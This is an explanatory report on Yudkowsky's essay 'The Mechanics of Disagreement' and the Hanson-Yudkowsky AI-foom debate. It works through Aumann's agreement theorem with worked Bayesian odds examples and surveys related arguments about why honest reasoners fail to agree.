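# "The Mechanics of Disagreement": Yudkowsky on why honest reasoners fail to agree

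## What were Hanson and Yudkowsky arguing about, and why should they have agreed?

"The Mechanics of Disagreement" is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, about why two people who both try to reason well can still disagree after hearing each other out. He posted it on 10 December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about systematic mistakes in human thinking. For about four weeks he had been arguing there with the blog's other main contributor, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Both men knew a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann that seems to rule out such lasting disagreement between ideal reasoners, and both accepted that its lesson applied to people like themselves.

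### The debate over foom

Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about how suddenly AI would advance. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the posts. Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), expected what they called foom, a fast, local jump in one AI's abilities as it improves itself. He argued that natural selection produced ever more complicated animals, but the animals hardly ever changed how natural selection works, and that human science has likewise left the human brain as it was. An AI that could rewrite its own code would break that pattern, because each improvement would make it better at finding the next one. In a rough version of the argument, he guessed that any AI that took off at all would need either less than a week or more than a century.

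Hanson's doubts were mostly about the word "local". He asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose staff would improve a set of tools, use them to make further improvements, and keep the results to themselves until they could dominate most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to this. Engelbart was the engineer whose team first showed the public a computer mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

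Hanson guessed that an economy with machine intelligence would double every week to every month, but he expected the growth to spread across the whole economy. Bryan Caplan, an economist who took Hanson's side on Econlib (2013), called this picture "gradual and decentralized" despite the fast doubling. Neither debater changed the other's mind much. On 8 December Yudkowsky wrote that he felt burned by the conversation and doubted that they would finish it.

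### Aumann's theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) gives a reason to be surprised when two people argue for a month and fail to agree. The paper considers what are now usually called ideal Bayesians, reasoners who hold their beliefs as probabilities and update them on evidence exactly as probability theory requires. Such a reasoner's probability for a claim before taking some evidence into account is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. Aumann proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

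Two people with a common prior would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Their current beliefs can still differ, but only because they have different information.

Common knowledge requires that both people know something, that both know that both know it, and so on without end. Aumann gave a small counterexample, restated here with cards, to show that knowing each other's opinions is not enough to guarantee agreement. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and the claim at issue is that the card is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is the 4. Suppose it is the 1. Ann knows that the card is low, so she gives the claim a probability of 1/2. Bob knows only that it is a 1, 2 or 3, so he gives it 1/3. Ann can work out Bob's probability because he would give the same one for either low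 card. Bob can work out Ann's because she would give 1/2 whether the card was low or high. They therefore know each other's probabilities but still disagree.

The gap can last because, for all Bob knows, the card is the 3, in which case Ann wouldn't know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1. If Bob now says "1/3" aloud, Ann learns nothing new about the card, but it becomes public that the card is not the 4. If she then repeats "1/2", Bob can rule out the 3 as well, because her probability would have dropped to zero if the card were the 3. He moves to 1/2, and they agree.

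The proof is short. Ann gives the claim the same probability in every situation that fits what is common knowledge between her and Bob, so her average over those situations is that same number. The same is true of Bob. Each average is also the probability of the claim under their shared prior, given that the truth is one of those situations, so Ann's and Bob's probabilities must be equal.

The two need not have seen the same evidence for this to hold, because a sincere opinion is itself evidence of what its holder has seen. In Aumann's own illustration, two people start out thinking every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each makes one private toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows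 how many tosses the other made, a single exchange may not be enough, because they can't tell how much evidence is behind each number. Three heads in four tosses, for example, would also give 2/3.

### Odds, and how an opinion moves its hearer

The arithmetic of such exchanges is simplest in odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1:1, 80% is 4:1, and 25% is 1:3. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

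posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If someone thinks rain is as likely as not, and then sees a drop in air pressure that is four times as likely before rain as before a dry day, their odds of rain go from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. Each further independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its own ratio. The rule also works in reverse, so a careful reasoner who began at even odds and now says 80% must have seen evidence with a ratio of 4:1. Yudkowsky's essay begins with this kind of inference, drawn from an AI's statement that there is an 80% probability that a fair coin came up heads.

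When two people's evidence may overlap, multiplying their likelihood ratios can count some of it twice. Suppose a coin comes up heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with both possibilities equally likely at the start. Someone flips it twice. Ann and Bob each see one flip, chosen independently at random. Each knows which flip they saw, but not which the other saw. Both see heads. Heads is nine times as probable if the coin favours heads, so each moves from odds of 1:1 to 9:1, or a 90% probability that it does.

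Ann says "90%", and Bob infers that she saw heads. If he were sure that she had watched the other flip, he would multiply by nine again and reach 81:1, almost 99%. If he were sure that she had watched the same flip as he did, her opinion would add nothing and he would stay at 90%. He has to allow for both. Given that he saw heads himself, the probability that Ann also saw heads is

- ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.95 if the coin favours heads
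- ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55 if it favours tails

The likelihood ratio of Ann's announcement is therefore 0.95 / 0.55, or about 1.73. This raises Bob's odds from 9:1 to about 15.5:1, or 94%, which he announces. He would have said 50% if he had seen tails, so Ann now knows that he saw heads. She does the same calculation and also arrives at 94%.

Ann and Bob both believed 90% before either spoke, and both ended at 94%, so the theorem is not a rule for splitting the difference. Trading opinions can also be less informative than trading evidence. If Ann and Bob had told each other which flip they saw, they would have ended at either 90% or almost 99%, and either figure would have been better informed than 94%.

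### How long would agreement take?

John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that if two ideal Bayesians with a common prior keep announcing their current probabilities, and each updates on what the other announces, they reach common knowledge of their probabilities, and hence agreement, in a finite number of steps. They may still agree on a poor answer. Suppose Ann and Bob each roll a fair die in private and announce their probability that the two dice match. Each says 1/6 whatever the roll, so neither learns anything from the other's announcements, although they could settle the question by looking at both dice.

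Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, took up the problem after visiting Hanson's home page, as he explained in a talk, *The Communication Cost of Agreement* (2004). He at first suspected that honest people fail to agree because the conversation they would need, though finite, could be absurdly long. But in *The Complexity of Agreement*, he proved that two people with a common prior can, with high probability, come within ε of each other by exchanging some constant times 1/ε² bits, regardless of how much each of them knows. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, put rough figures on the result. After about a thousand bits, two Bayesians have less than a 10% chance of still differing by more than 10 percentage points. After about a million bits, they have less than a 1% chance of differing by more than one percentage point.

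A thousand bits fit in 125 typed characters, and "The Mechanics of Disagreement" begins on page 390 of the book of the foom debate. The conversation was therefore probably long enough for the two men to agree, at least if they met the theorem's other conditions. Limited computing power is a better excuse for their disagreement. Aaronson also found a way for reasoners with limited computing power to imitate ideal ones, but the time it needs grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶, and he called it impractical.

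Real arguments look very different from these exchanges. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice, having heard this, answers 90%. If both are ideal Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his next answer to be 90% on average, because her figure already takes into account whatever his 5% revealed. It might be 85% or 95%. Most people would guess that he'd move only to 10% or 15%. But if Alice can predict that his next answer will be lower than hers, at least one of them is failing to use what the other has said.

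### The need for mutual trust

Aaronson concluded that we have to return to the question of why people's priors differ. The philosopher Harvey Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, objected to this conclusion because Aumann's proof relies on more than its two stated conditions. It must also be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that each updates on it correctly, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that each updates only on truths. Lederman constructed cases in which one of these assumptions fails and people with a common prior openly disagree.

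The assumption about correct updating is the one that bears most on Hanson and Yudkowsky. Lederman's case for it can be restated as a roll of a fair die. The claim is that the die shows a 1 or a 6. Arnheim learns whether the number is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6), and gives the claim a probability of 1/3 either way. Diotima learns whether the number is at most 2. The die shows a 1, so she correctly gives the claim 1/2. If Arnheim could rely on her reasoning, he would infer from her 1/2 that the die shows a 1 or a 2, since she ought to say 1/4 on any higher number, and he would move to 1/2 himself. But Diotima overrates the 6 on the higher numbers, and would say 1/2 then as well. Arnheim therefore can't rule out a 3. He learns nothing from her opinion and stays at 1/3, however thoroughly each knows the other's probability. Neither has made a mistake on this roll, but the possibility that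 Diotima might have is enough to keep them from agreeing.

Aumann himself noted that people who respect each other's acumen may still ascribe to each other errors in calculating posteriors, and he had in mind systematic biases more than slips of arithmetic. Yudkowsky described something close to this early in the foom debate, in a comment that he and Hanson reprint. He wrote that they were approaching the problem from such different angles that each found it more obvious that the other was wrong than that the other was rational.

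### The norm both men accepted

Hanson and his colleague Tyler Cowen had already considered how far this sort of distrust can excuse disagreement. They call a disagreement honest when the two sides respect each other's relevant abilities and take each stated opinion as its holder's best estimate of the truth. In their example, two witnesses see a speeding car. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. Mary has no good reason to favour her own impression merely because it is hers. If she has better eyesight, she may give her impression more weight, but then John should give it more weight too. If they are unsure whose eyesight is better, they should combine what they know about that as well.

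The witnesses also don't need to be certain of each other. Cowen and Hanson argue that if they share a common prior and each sees only a small chance that the other is dishonest or has misheard, their opinions can differ only slightly. This somewhat weakens Lederman's case, which depends on considerable doubt, since Arnheim gives a probability of 1/3 to the one roll that would have misled Diotima.

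Cowen and Hanson concluded that most actual disagreement is dishonest. People assume without much evidence that they reason better than others, and they criticise the same assumption in others. By a rough estimate, if one in ten thousand of the world's two million academics met the standard, and each academic had a thousand long conversations, about ten pairs should have found each other and stopped disagreeing on matters where self-flattery plays a part. Cowen and Hanson knew of no such pair, apart from cults and fans, and they observed that academics who accept the theory still disagree, even with each other.

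Yudkowsky accepted the same norm during the foom debate. On 6 December 2008, four days before he posted "The Mechanics of Disagreement", he wrote in *Is That Your True Rejection?* that he and Hanson both believed two rationalists should not have common knowledge of a disagreement "unless something is very wrong".

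## How does the essay explain a disagreement that persists?

"The Mechanics of Disagreement" opens by stating Aumann's agreement theorem in one sentence, without giving its conditions or naming Aumann. Yudkowsky then asks what could be going wrong when two "rationalist wannabes", people who try to reason well but sometimes fail, have common knowledge that they disagree. He answers that they differ over how far to trust each person's reasoning and have no good way to settle this.

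### What a stated opinion reveals

Yudkowsky starts with an AI that assigns an 80% probability to heads on a fair coin, which implies that it has evidence favoring heads by 4:1. He adds that believing the AI follows from knowing how it works, not from charity.

One reader with a background in scientific instruments commented that two instruments will of course agree if they are built alike and measure the same object. Another replied that two reasoners measure different objects, since each has different evidence, but that they should end up agreeing because each also measures the other.

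In Yudkowsky's next step, the listener replies. Yudkowsky doesn't name the two people, so this report again calls them Ann and Bob. Ann says "80% heads", and Bob takes this into account and says "25%". If Bob trusts Ann's reasoning completely and their evidence is independent, he has multiplied her odds of 4:1 by the likelihood ratio of his own evidence to get 1:3. That ratio must therefore be 1:12, which strongly favours tails. Ann also gets 1:3 when she multiplies her 4:1 by his 1:12, so she should drop from 80% to 25% without having heard any arguments.

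### When the listener distrusts the speaker

This all depends on Bob having fully counted Ann's evidence. Aumann set a similar condition when he wrote that two people who tell each other their posteriors make them common knowledge if they also trust each other. If Bob doubts Ann's reasoning, his 25% won't fully reflect her evidence, and she shouldn't simply adopt it.

Yudkowsky thinks that people's incomplete trust in each other doesn't by itself justify agreeing to disagree, because they shouldn't completely trust themselves either. Ann's arguments may feel to her as strong as 40:1, which would justify a probability of about 98%. Because she knows she makes mistakes, she discounts them to 4:1 and says 80%. Bob thinks she still hasn't allowed enough for her mistakes and that her arguments are worth only 2:1.

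Yudkowsky says that if Ann is sure Bob's extra discount of her evidence is wrong, she might bet on heads at 57%, but his arithmetic is mistaken. He multiplies the 2:1 that Bob assigns to Ann's evidence by the 1:6 that Bob's own evidence must then have been, and gives the final odds as 2:6. Those odds are 25%, which is Bob's answer. If Ann thinks Bob's extra discount is unjustified, she has no reason to use his 2:1. She should multiply her own 4:1 by Bob's 1:6.

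Her answer depends on how much of her evidence Bob's 25% already includes:

| How Bob counted Ann's evidence | What Bob must have seen himself | What Ann should now believe |
|---|---|---|
| In full, at 4:1 | 1:12 | 4:12, or 25% |
| At 2:1 | 1:6 | 4:6, or 40% |
| Not at all | 1:3 | 4:3, or about 57% |

The correct figure for the case Yudkowsky describes is 40%. His 57% fits a listener who ignores Ann, and he may have calculated it for such a case before changing the example, though this is only an inference from the numbers. In a comment that is evidently his, he admits he was "just silly" when he changed some figures from 90% and 9:1. The 2013 book still gives 57% with the 2:6.

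The argument still holds when the mistake is corrected. With the right numbers, Ann ends at 40% and Bob at 25%, or odds of 4:6 and 2:6. Those odds differ by a factor of two, which is exactly how much Ann and Bob differ about the strength of her arguments. They have pooled everything else, so they still disagree about the coin only because they disagree about Ann.

Yudkowsky notes that his figure assumes Ann fully trusts Bob's 1:6. The gap is wider if she thinks he overrates himself too. If she counts his evidence as only 1:2, she ends at 4:2, or 67%. She and Bob are then on opposite sides of even odds, and each thinks the other is overconfident.

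### Changing one's mind is not a concession

Yudkowsky warns against the common habit of treating an argument as a negotiation, in which someone who gives up a point is owed one in return. He writes that a change of belief is "an advantage you take for your own benefit", because it makes your picture of the world more accurate, and that nobody should change a belief for someone else's sake. He recalls reading that con artists work mainly by convincing a victim that they trust him, so that the victim feels obliged to trust them back.

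The coin example shows that the rules of bargaining are a bad fit for disagreement. Suppose Bob trusts Ann fully and replies 40% instead of 25%. His own evidence must then have been 1:6, and Ann should move to 40%. The closer Bob's answer is to hers, the less she has to move. In a negotiation, a more generous offer from Bob would instead put pressure on Ann to make a bigger concession in return.

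A reader commenting on the essay made this point more generally. Learning how far someone else has changed their view should, on average, change your own belief by zero, because you already expected them to move by some amount. If they move further than you expected, you learn that they were less certain than you thought.

### Who is the better judge of Ann?

Yudkowsky lists three things you could convince a rationalist of to get them to adopt your opinion. The first is that you have all their evidence and have already taken it into account. The second is that you already fully trust their opinions as evidence, so your estimate includes whatever they know. The third is that you know better than they do how far they should be trusted.

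Hal Finney, a cryptographer who often took part in discussions on the blog, disliked the talk of persuasion and commented that a truth-seeker should never want to persuade anyone. He also asked whether Yudkowsky and someone like Hanson would reach agreement if they took turns stating their estimates, with no arguments allowed. The question would be one in which neither had much invested, such as which of two coming films would earn more. Another reader replied that people had already tried something similar a few times on another blog, Black Belt Bayesian.

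Yudkowsky calls it "the really sticky point" when one person claims to judge another's reliability better than that person can. People have better access to their own minds than to anyone else's, so Ann may remember how carefully she checked a step, or whether a conclusion came from a long calculation or a hunch, while Bob has to guess. But Ann also has stronger motives than Bob to be overconfident about her own reasoning.

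Yudkowsky offers no rule for weighing these two factors against each other. He also expects that arguing about it would not help much, because Ann and Bob would be arguing about Ann's case rather than about which factor matters more in general. Ann would say that Bob had made too little allowance for what she can see of her own thinking, and Bob would say that she had made too little allowance for her wish to be right. Each would then be judging the other's assessment of Ann, and because both factors affect that judgment too, they would face the same problem again.

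### The climb to the meta level

Object-level arguments are about the question itself, and meta-level arguments are about how reliable the people arguing are. Yudkowsky says that, in theory, everything can and must be resolved at the meta level. If Ann and Bob agreed on how much her arguments were worth, they would agree about the coin. But he thinks that when real people trace their disagreement that far, the argument "trails off into psychoanalysis and noise". If he had to choose one reason why two would-be rationalists can't agree in practice, he would choose this.

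The foom debate had produced an example two days earlier. Within a few comments, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, the two went from discussing how fast AI would improve to discussing who would make an unbiased referee. Hanson said that most readers of the blog couldn't tell whose model of growth had been better vetted, and that the best judges were the thousands of specialists who had worked on such models for decades. Yudkowsky answered that he wouldn't necessarily trust those specialists, since their profession had never required them to deal with nonhumans, but he suggested asking James Miller, who had written a guest post for the debate. Hanson wasn't sure Miller had done much research on economic growth and proposed his colleague Garrett Jones. Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson had already discussed the issue with Jones, because he himself avoided citing people whose views he had influenced.

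In the post above those comments, Yudkowsky had also suggested that he and Hanson pictured the outcome of a takeoff very differently, and that this was probably giving the disagreement "emotional fuel". He allowed that others could suspect emotion was influencing him too, since he might be unwilling to accept the future that Hanson expected.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that most arguments get this far. He guesses that two rationalists would mostly trade object-level arguments, and that at their most meta, each would try to convince the other that they had already taken the other's arguments into account. In *Seq Rerun*, a later discussion thread about the essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader doubted this. The reader argued that if most people on the forum were aspiring rationalists, the description should fit most of their disagreements, and it didn't seem to. The reader suggested that people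 pick a recent argument in which they had no stake and work out why the participants disagreed. Yudkowsky's essay contains no such analysis, so his account of what usually happens is an informed guess.

### Three reasons for holding out

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky lists what someone might say to justify a lasting disagreement:

- The other person's object-level arguments are clearly flawed. However much he trusted someone, he says, he would not believe them if they told him that rocks fall upward.
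- The other person is clearly not taking my arguments into account, whereas I have understood theirs and allowed for them.
- The other person is clearly biased in how far they trust themselves, whereas I discount my own beliefs as evenhandedly as anyone else's.

Both debaters were saying things like this at the time. On the day the essay appeared, Hanson wrote that "there's just not much there" at the core of Yudkowsky's argument. The day before, Hanson had posted a summary of Yudkowsky's vision of the future, and Yudkowsky complained that it didn't represent his views "even poorly".

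Yudkowsky is uneasy about his own list because he thinks that having reasons ready to show other people is already the wrong frame of mind for resolving a disagreement. He also points out that creationists use all three arguments to explain why they keep disagreeing with scientists, which is why he puts "clearly" into each one. He suggests that if a failure isn't obvious even to onlookers, perhaps you shouldn't be confident of resolving the disagreement there.

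Yudkowsky adds that a failure at one level implies failures at the levels above it, although those may be harder to see. Someone who keeps insisting that rocks fall upward is presumably also ignoring good arguments and trusting themselves too much, but an onlooker may be sure only that they are wrong about the rocks.

The appeal to onlookers works well in a dispute about falling rocks but less well in one about creationism, because a creationist can find plenty of onlookers who agree with him, and someone then has to decide whose view counts. It would have given neither man much support in the foom debate, where Hanson had just said that most of their readers were in no position to judge.

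### Hanson's and Finney's objections

In the only comment printed below the essay, Hanson points out that the three reasons need an extra condition. Suppose Ann knows that Bob would keep disagreeing with her only if she had clearly failed in one of these ways. If he kept disagreeing, she would infer that she had failed and back down. Bob can therefore go on disagreeing with her only if she does not believe that he is this careful. Two people who both followed Yudkowsky's rule, and knew that the other did too, would still end up agreeing.

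In another comment, Finney went through the reasons one at a time. He wrote that calling someone's arguments clearly flawed means calling the person irrational. He agreed that irrationality can explain a disagreement, but noted that it would be enough for either party to be irrational, and that your own reasoning may be what is badly flawed. He thought the complaint about bias was also a charge of irrationality.

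Yudkowsky thought the complaint that the other person isn't listening explained nothing. Even someone with no time to study your arguments should be moved by knowing that you understand both sides and still disagree. If they aren't moved, yet are rational and think you are too, they must have good reasons you haven't seen, and you should start changing your mind.

The corrected coin example supports this reply but also shows what it assumes. Suppose Bob ignored Ann's evidence, so that his 25% reflects only his own 1:3. Ann is right to answer 57%. But Bob now hears that she knows his opinion and still says 57%, and if he trusts her reasoning, he should move to 57% too. He can stay at 25% only if he doubts that she has weighed the evidence properly. So Finney is right that a failure to listen can't sustain a disagreement by itself. It also takes distrust, which Yudkowsky had blamed from the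 start.

Finney's conclusion was much harsher than Yudkowsky's. He wrote that anyone who ends a conversation by agreeing to disagree is calling the other person irrational, dishonest or uninterested in the truth, and that "there is no respectful way to agree to disagree." One reader asked whether you couldn't still respect someone overall while thinking them irrational enough to keep disagreeing with them about one issue. The reader also warned that if you regard disagreement as disrespectful and disrespect as bad, you will be biased towards agreeing, and agreement reached out of politeness would be no more accurate than agreement reached by bargaining.

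### Finding the exact difference

A year later, another reader answered Finney using Hanson's term "Bayesian wannabe", which means someone who tries to reason as a Bayesian but makes computational errors. Two such people can disagree because they started with different priors or because they computed differently. The reader granted that both kinds of difference are irrational, but argued that evolution has probably given people random differences of both kinds and that nobody knows how to remove them, so many disagreements may still be honest and reasonable. Nobody has to conclude that the other person is lying or unusually irrational.

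Finney had heard a similar answer before. In a mailing list message titled *Re: Overconfidence and meta-rationality*, Finney (2005) asked Russell Wallace, who disagreed with Yudkowsky, whether having Yudkowsky's experiences would have led him to Yudkowsky's probabilities. Wallace said no, partly because beliefs also depend on genes.

The reader thought that a debate between Bayesian wannabes should aim to pinpoint the differences in priors and computation that caused the disagreement, not to reach immediate agreement. They could then look for tools to resolve those differences, or invent some. In the coin example, Ann and Bob would do better to ask why she cut her arguments by a factor of ten and he by a factor of twenty than to keep repeating 40% and 25%.

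Another comment on the essay had suggested how such a search might begin. In its example, Yudkowsky keeps a coin for a week, tosses it occasionally without taking notes, and afterwards remembers about 20 tosses, of which he is 90% confident that 15 were heads. Hanson has the coin the next week, remembers about 40 tosses, and is 80% confident that 10 were heads. They can then trace at least a random sample of these memories back to something they can check. But this works only where there is something to check, and in 2008 there was very little to check for a forecast about self-improving AI.

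Hanson replied to the reader that a simpler way to resolve a disagreement was to move your opinion towards the other person's. He felt entitled to call failing to do so irrational if it makes you less accurate on average. The reader asked how far to move, which cases the average covered, and whose computation it relied on. Someone else suggested working out how far to move from how confident you are and how confident you think your opponent is, but Ann and Bob had already tried that and still ended up at 40% and 25%.

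Hanson's blog post *A Model Disagreement* takes up the question of how far to move. It describes two Bayesian wannabes who know that they make mistakes and try to adjust for them. They are trying to estimate the sum of many clues. On each turn, one of them sees a new clue and the other's latest estimate, then gives an estimate. To adjust correctly, they need to know how large each person's mistakes tend to be, which is what Ann and Bob couldn't agree on.

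## Can unshared intuitions or different priors justify holding out?

"The Mechanics of Disagreement" says little about where each side's arguments come from. Two posts Yudkowsky wrote earlier the same week discuss this and suggest an excuse for holding out. If Ann has good reasons that she can't put into words, perhaps she needn't give way to Bob, who can't see them. She might also say that she and Bob began with different priors. Hanson had published an argument against each excuse before the foom debate began.

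### Reasons that are hard to share

In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky describes people who cite his lack of a PhD when they dismiss his ideas about superintelligence. He doubts this is their real reason, since nobody raises it when he writes about human rationality. He thinks they take the idea for science fiction or an apocalyptic cult, reject it at once, and look for a justification afterwards. He uses "true rejection" to mean whatever actually decided the matter at that first moment, even if better reasons exist. His example is Eric Drexler, an early advocate of molecular nanotechnology, whose critics asked for technical details or told him to come back with a PhD. Drexler spent six years supplying the details and earned the PhD, but Yudkowsky never heard that the critics changed their minds.

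Yudkowsky suspects that if two rationalists still disagree after a first exchange, the true sources of the disagreement are hard to communicate or hard to expose. He gives nine examples:

- scientific or mathematical knowledge that is sound but that few people have
- long inferential distances, where the listener lacks many steps of background
- intuitions that are hard to put into words, perhaps because they come from picturing something specific
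- the outlook of a profession, which may have good reason for it
- patterns that someone has learned to recognise from experience
- sheer habits of thought
- an emotional commitment to a particular outcome
- fear that a past mistake will come to light
- deep self-deception, out of pride or for some other personal benefit

Yudkowsky argues that if people could easily state their real reasons for disagreeing, the disagreement would hardly have lasted past the first meeting. He suggests that both sides ask themselves whether the objection they have given is their "true rejection," the real reason they disagree. They may also ask each other whether a simple-sounding reason really comes from an intuition or a professional outlook, but they should leave the other person to consider the more embarrassing possibilities privately.

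Hanson commented that a person need not have one true objection, because many factors can together produce an estimate. He thought it could certainly be relevant whether people with PhDs had reviewed Yudkowsky's claims, and what they said.

### Looking for the source of a belief

Two days later, in *True Sources of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky reported trying this on himself. On his daily walk, he had worn himself out asking what he thought he knew, and why, about how much of the AI problem comes down to a few large insights and how much is unavoidable detail. He was trying either to find the reasons for his belief or to doubt it enough to think again. He didn't see how Hanson could have done this for him, and he presumed that he had no better access to Hanson's real reasons than Hanson had to his.

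Yudkowsky had picked the right question, because Hanson had written the day before that the dispute came down to how powerful "architecture" is in AI and how quickly people can find insights about it. By architecture he meant a system's most basic and least modular features, as opposed to its "content", the many small features that accumulate over time. If AI improves mostly by gaining content, and developers share it, one project can hardly get far ahead of the rest. Even twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by only about a million, which Hanson thought nowhere near enough. He asked why Yudkowsky, if he had such revolutionary clues, couldn't simply tell people what they were.

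Yudkowsky doesn't say in his post what he found on his walk. Hanson took the post's later paragraphs about the human brain to be the answer, and quoted them as such in *What Core Argument?*. Yudkowsky replied that they had nothing to do with the question, which was "simply what I actually happened to be doing that day."

On 11 December Yudkowsky listed his positions without defending them. He wrote that intelligence is mostly about architecture, and architecture mostly about deep insights, and he acknowledged that he hadn't yet said much about this on the blog. His example of a deep insight was Bayes nets, diagrams for reasoning about how uncertain things depend on each other. He also asked readers to compare how lawful intelligence seemed to them now with how lawful it had seemed before they started reading the blog, and to extrapolate. This exercise might help a reader acquire his intuition,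 but it gives readers who don't share that intuition little to check.

### Closed boxes and untested abstractions

Yudkowsky guessed that he and Hanson disagreed about what to leave out. He complained that Hanson's forecasts were full of "little black boxes" that behaved like humans but cost less to make. He wanted to open the box and ask what happens when the brain is made bigger, faster or redesigned. Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, so he saw no physical obstacle to a brain that thinks a million times faster. He also didn't think that having more brains could make up for speed or design. A chimpanzee's brain has a quarter of the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees don't equal one human, and ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years.

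Hanson answered that any model usable for forecasting has to leave out almost everything, and that modelers should worry about the omissions that would mislead us most. Physicists, for example, treat masses as points unless they have a reason not to. He found it odd that economists were accused of assuming too much humanity, because people usually complain of the opposite, and he said that economists usually can't tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs. Economic models also allow for every kind of product to improve, and he saw no reason why parts of minds should be an exception. He and Yudkowsky had been debating how easily people could improve those parts and how much they would gain.

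Hanson's complaint was that Yudkowsky relied on abstractions that nobody had tested against experience. Yudkowsky replied with a small model of researchers who run on the computers they design. Suppose that the speed of computers grows exponentially with the research time put into them. If y is the research time that these researchers have lived through, their speed is e^y, and so

dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

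Each doubling of speed then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes eighteen months, the next takes nine, and the speed would become infinite after three years. Yudkowsky claimed only that the pattern would hold for as long as computers would otherwise have kept improving exponentially. He asked readers to forget the conclusions and compare this argument with Hanson's published model of growth with machine intelligence. He thought experience supported his argument as well as it supported Hanson's model, or slightly better, and wondered whether Hanson's real reason for rejecting it was something else.

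Hanson said he had also given more detailed reasons. One was that chip makers such as Intel will trade a worker's speed against salary and experience, so the little model, in which only speed counts, "misses an awful lot."

In *What Core Argument?*, Hanson added that the growth he understood Yudkowsky to expect, about sixty doublings in a week, was far beyond what most AI researchers or growth economists would estimate. He wrote that anyone can get runaway growth on paper by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out diminishing returns. In practice, he argued, dozens of factors usually develop together, with several such feedback loops among them, and growth usually stays exponential, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

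Yudkowsky replied that he didn't expect all this growth in a week. He imagined that it would take some number of years to bring an AI to a critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude to reach nanotechnology, and then improve further. He also argued that an AI could pass the human level just by correcting the visible flaws in human thinking, such as the time scientists spend on red herrings. Hanson answered that he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

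Both complaints have some force. The record Hanson relied on comes entirely from economies run by humans, so a model can fit it well and still be wrong about minds that work differently. The faults Yudkowsky saw in the brain suggest that something better is possible, but they don't show how many insights it would take or how soon one team could find them. Each man used judgement trained in his own field to decide which omission mattered most. Yudkowsky said as much when he saw an economist's outlook in Hanson's picture.

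### Does a hidden reason excuse a different number?

A reason's being hard to share doesn't alone excuse a lasting disagreement. Suppose a doctor recognises a rare disease at a glance but can't say how. A colleague who knows that she is right nine times out of ten can rely on her diagnosis without seeing the pattern. Aumann's theorem works in the same way, since ideal Bayesians need only each other's probabilities. The first five items on Yudkowsky's list are mostly ways of having information that others lack, which people can pass on by stating their opinions, while the last four are mostly ways of going wrong. Hanson had difficulty telling which applied to Yudkowsky, whose confidence would have looked much the same from outside in either case.

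Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?*, studied people in roughly this position. His "Bayesian wannabes" want to reason from a common prior but can't do all the necessary calculations. He proved that if two of them agree that their estimates pass certain easy consistency tests, they can agree to disagree about something only if they also agree to disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error.

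As a simplified case, suppose it is common knowledge that Ann estimates 120 beans in a jar and Bob estimates 90. In every situation that fits what is common knowledge between them, Ann would say 120 and Bob would say 90. Their common prior also gives an average number of beans over those situations, and an ideal Bayesian in either one's place would have to estimate that average. If it is 120, Bob's estimates are on average 30 too low, and if it is 90, Ann's are on average 30 too high. So if both stand by their estimates, they disagree about who errs more, and by the same 30 beans.

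The average covers all the situations, not just the actual one, so counting the beans in the jar wouldn't settle this. The average follows from the prior and from what is common knowledge, so it can be calculated, like a digit of π. People can learn a digit of π by asking a machine, and a colleague's errors from her record, but a perfect reasoner could have worked out either one without looking. In 1997 Hanson announced a draft of the paper on a mailing list under a blunter title, "Disagreements are about Computation, Not Information".

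This is close to what Yudkowsky later said in "The Mechanics of Disagreement", where Ann and Bob still differ about the coin only because they differ about how far to trust Ann. So Yudkowsky couldn't defend a lasting disagreement with Hanson just by saying he knew things about AI that Hanson didn't. He also had to believe Hanson was making the larger error in weighing what each of them said.

Aaronson's procedure for reasoners with limited computing power doesn't get around this. According to *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), an ideal Bayesian who read the transcript couldn't statistically distinguish the two reasoners from ideal Bayesians. But the two must begin with a common prior and agree about everything that doesn't depend on the state of the world, including their average errors, so the procedure can't settle the kind of disagreement that Hanson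 described.

### Where do different priors come from?

Two people with the same information who make no errors can still disagree if their priors differ. Cowen and Hanson thought typical disagreements could come from random influences on belief, combined with each person's prior belief that he reasons better than others. Aaronson remarked that if we keep tracing differences in priors back, we end up wondering whether DNA could encode them at conception.

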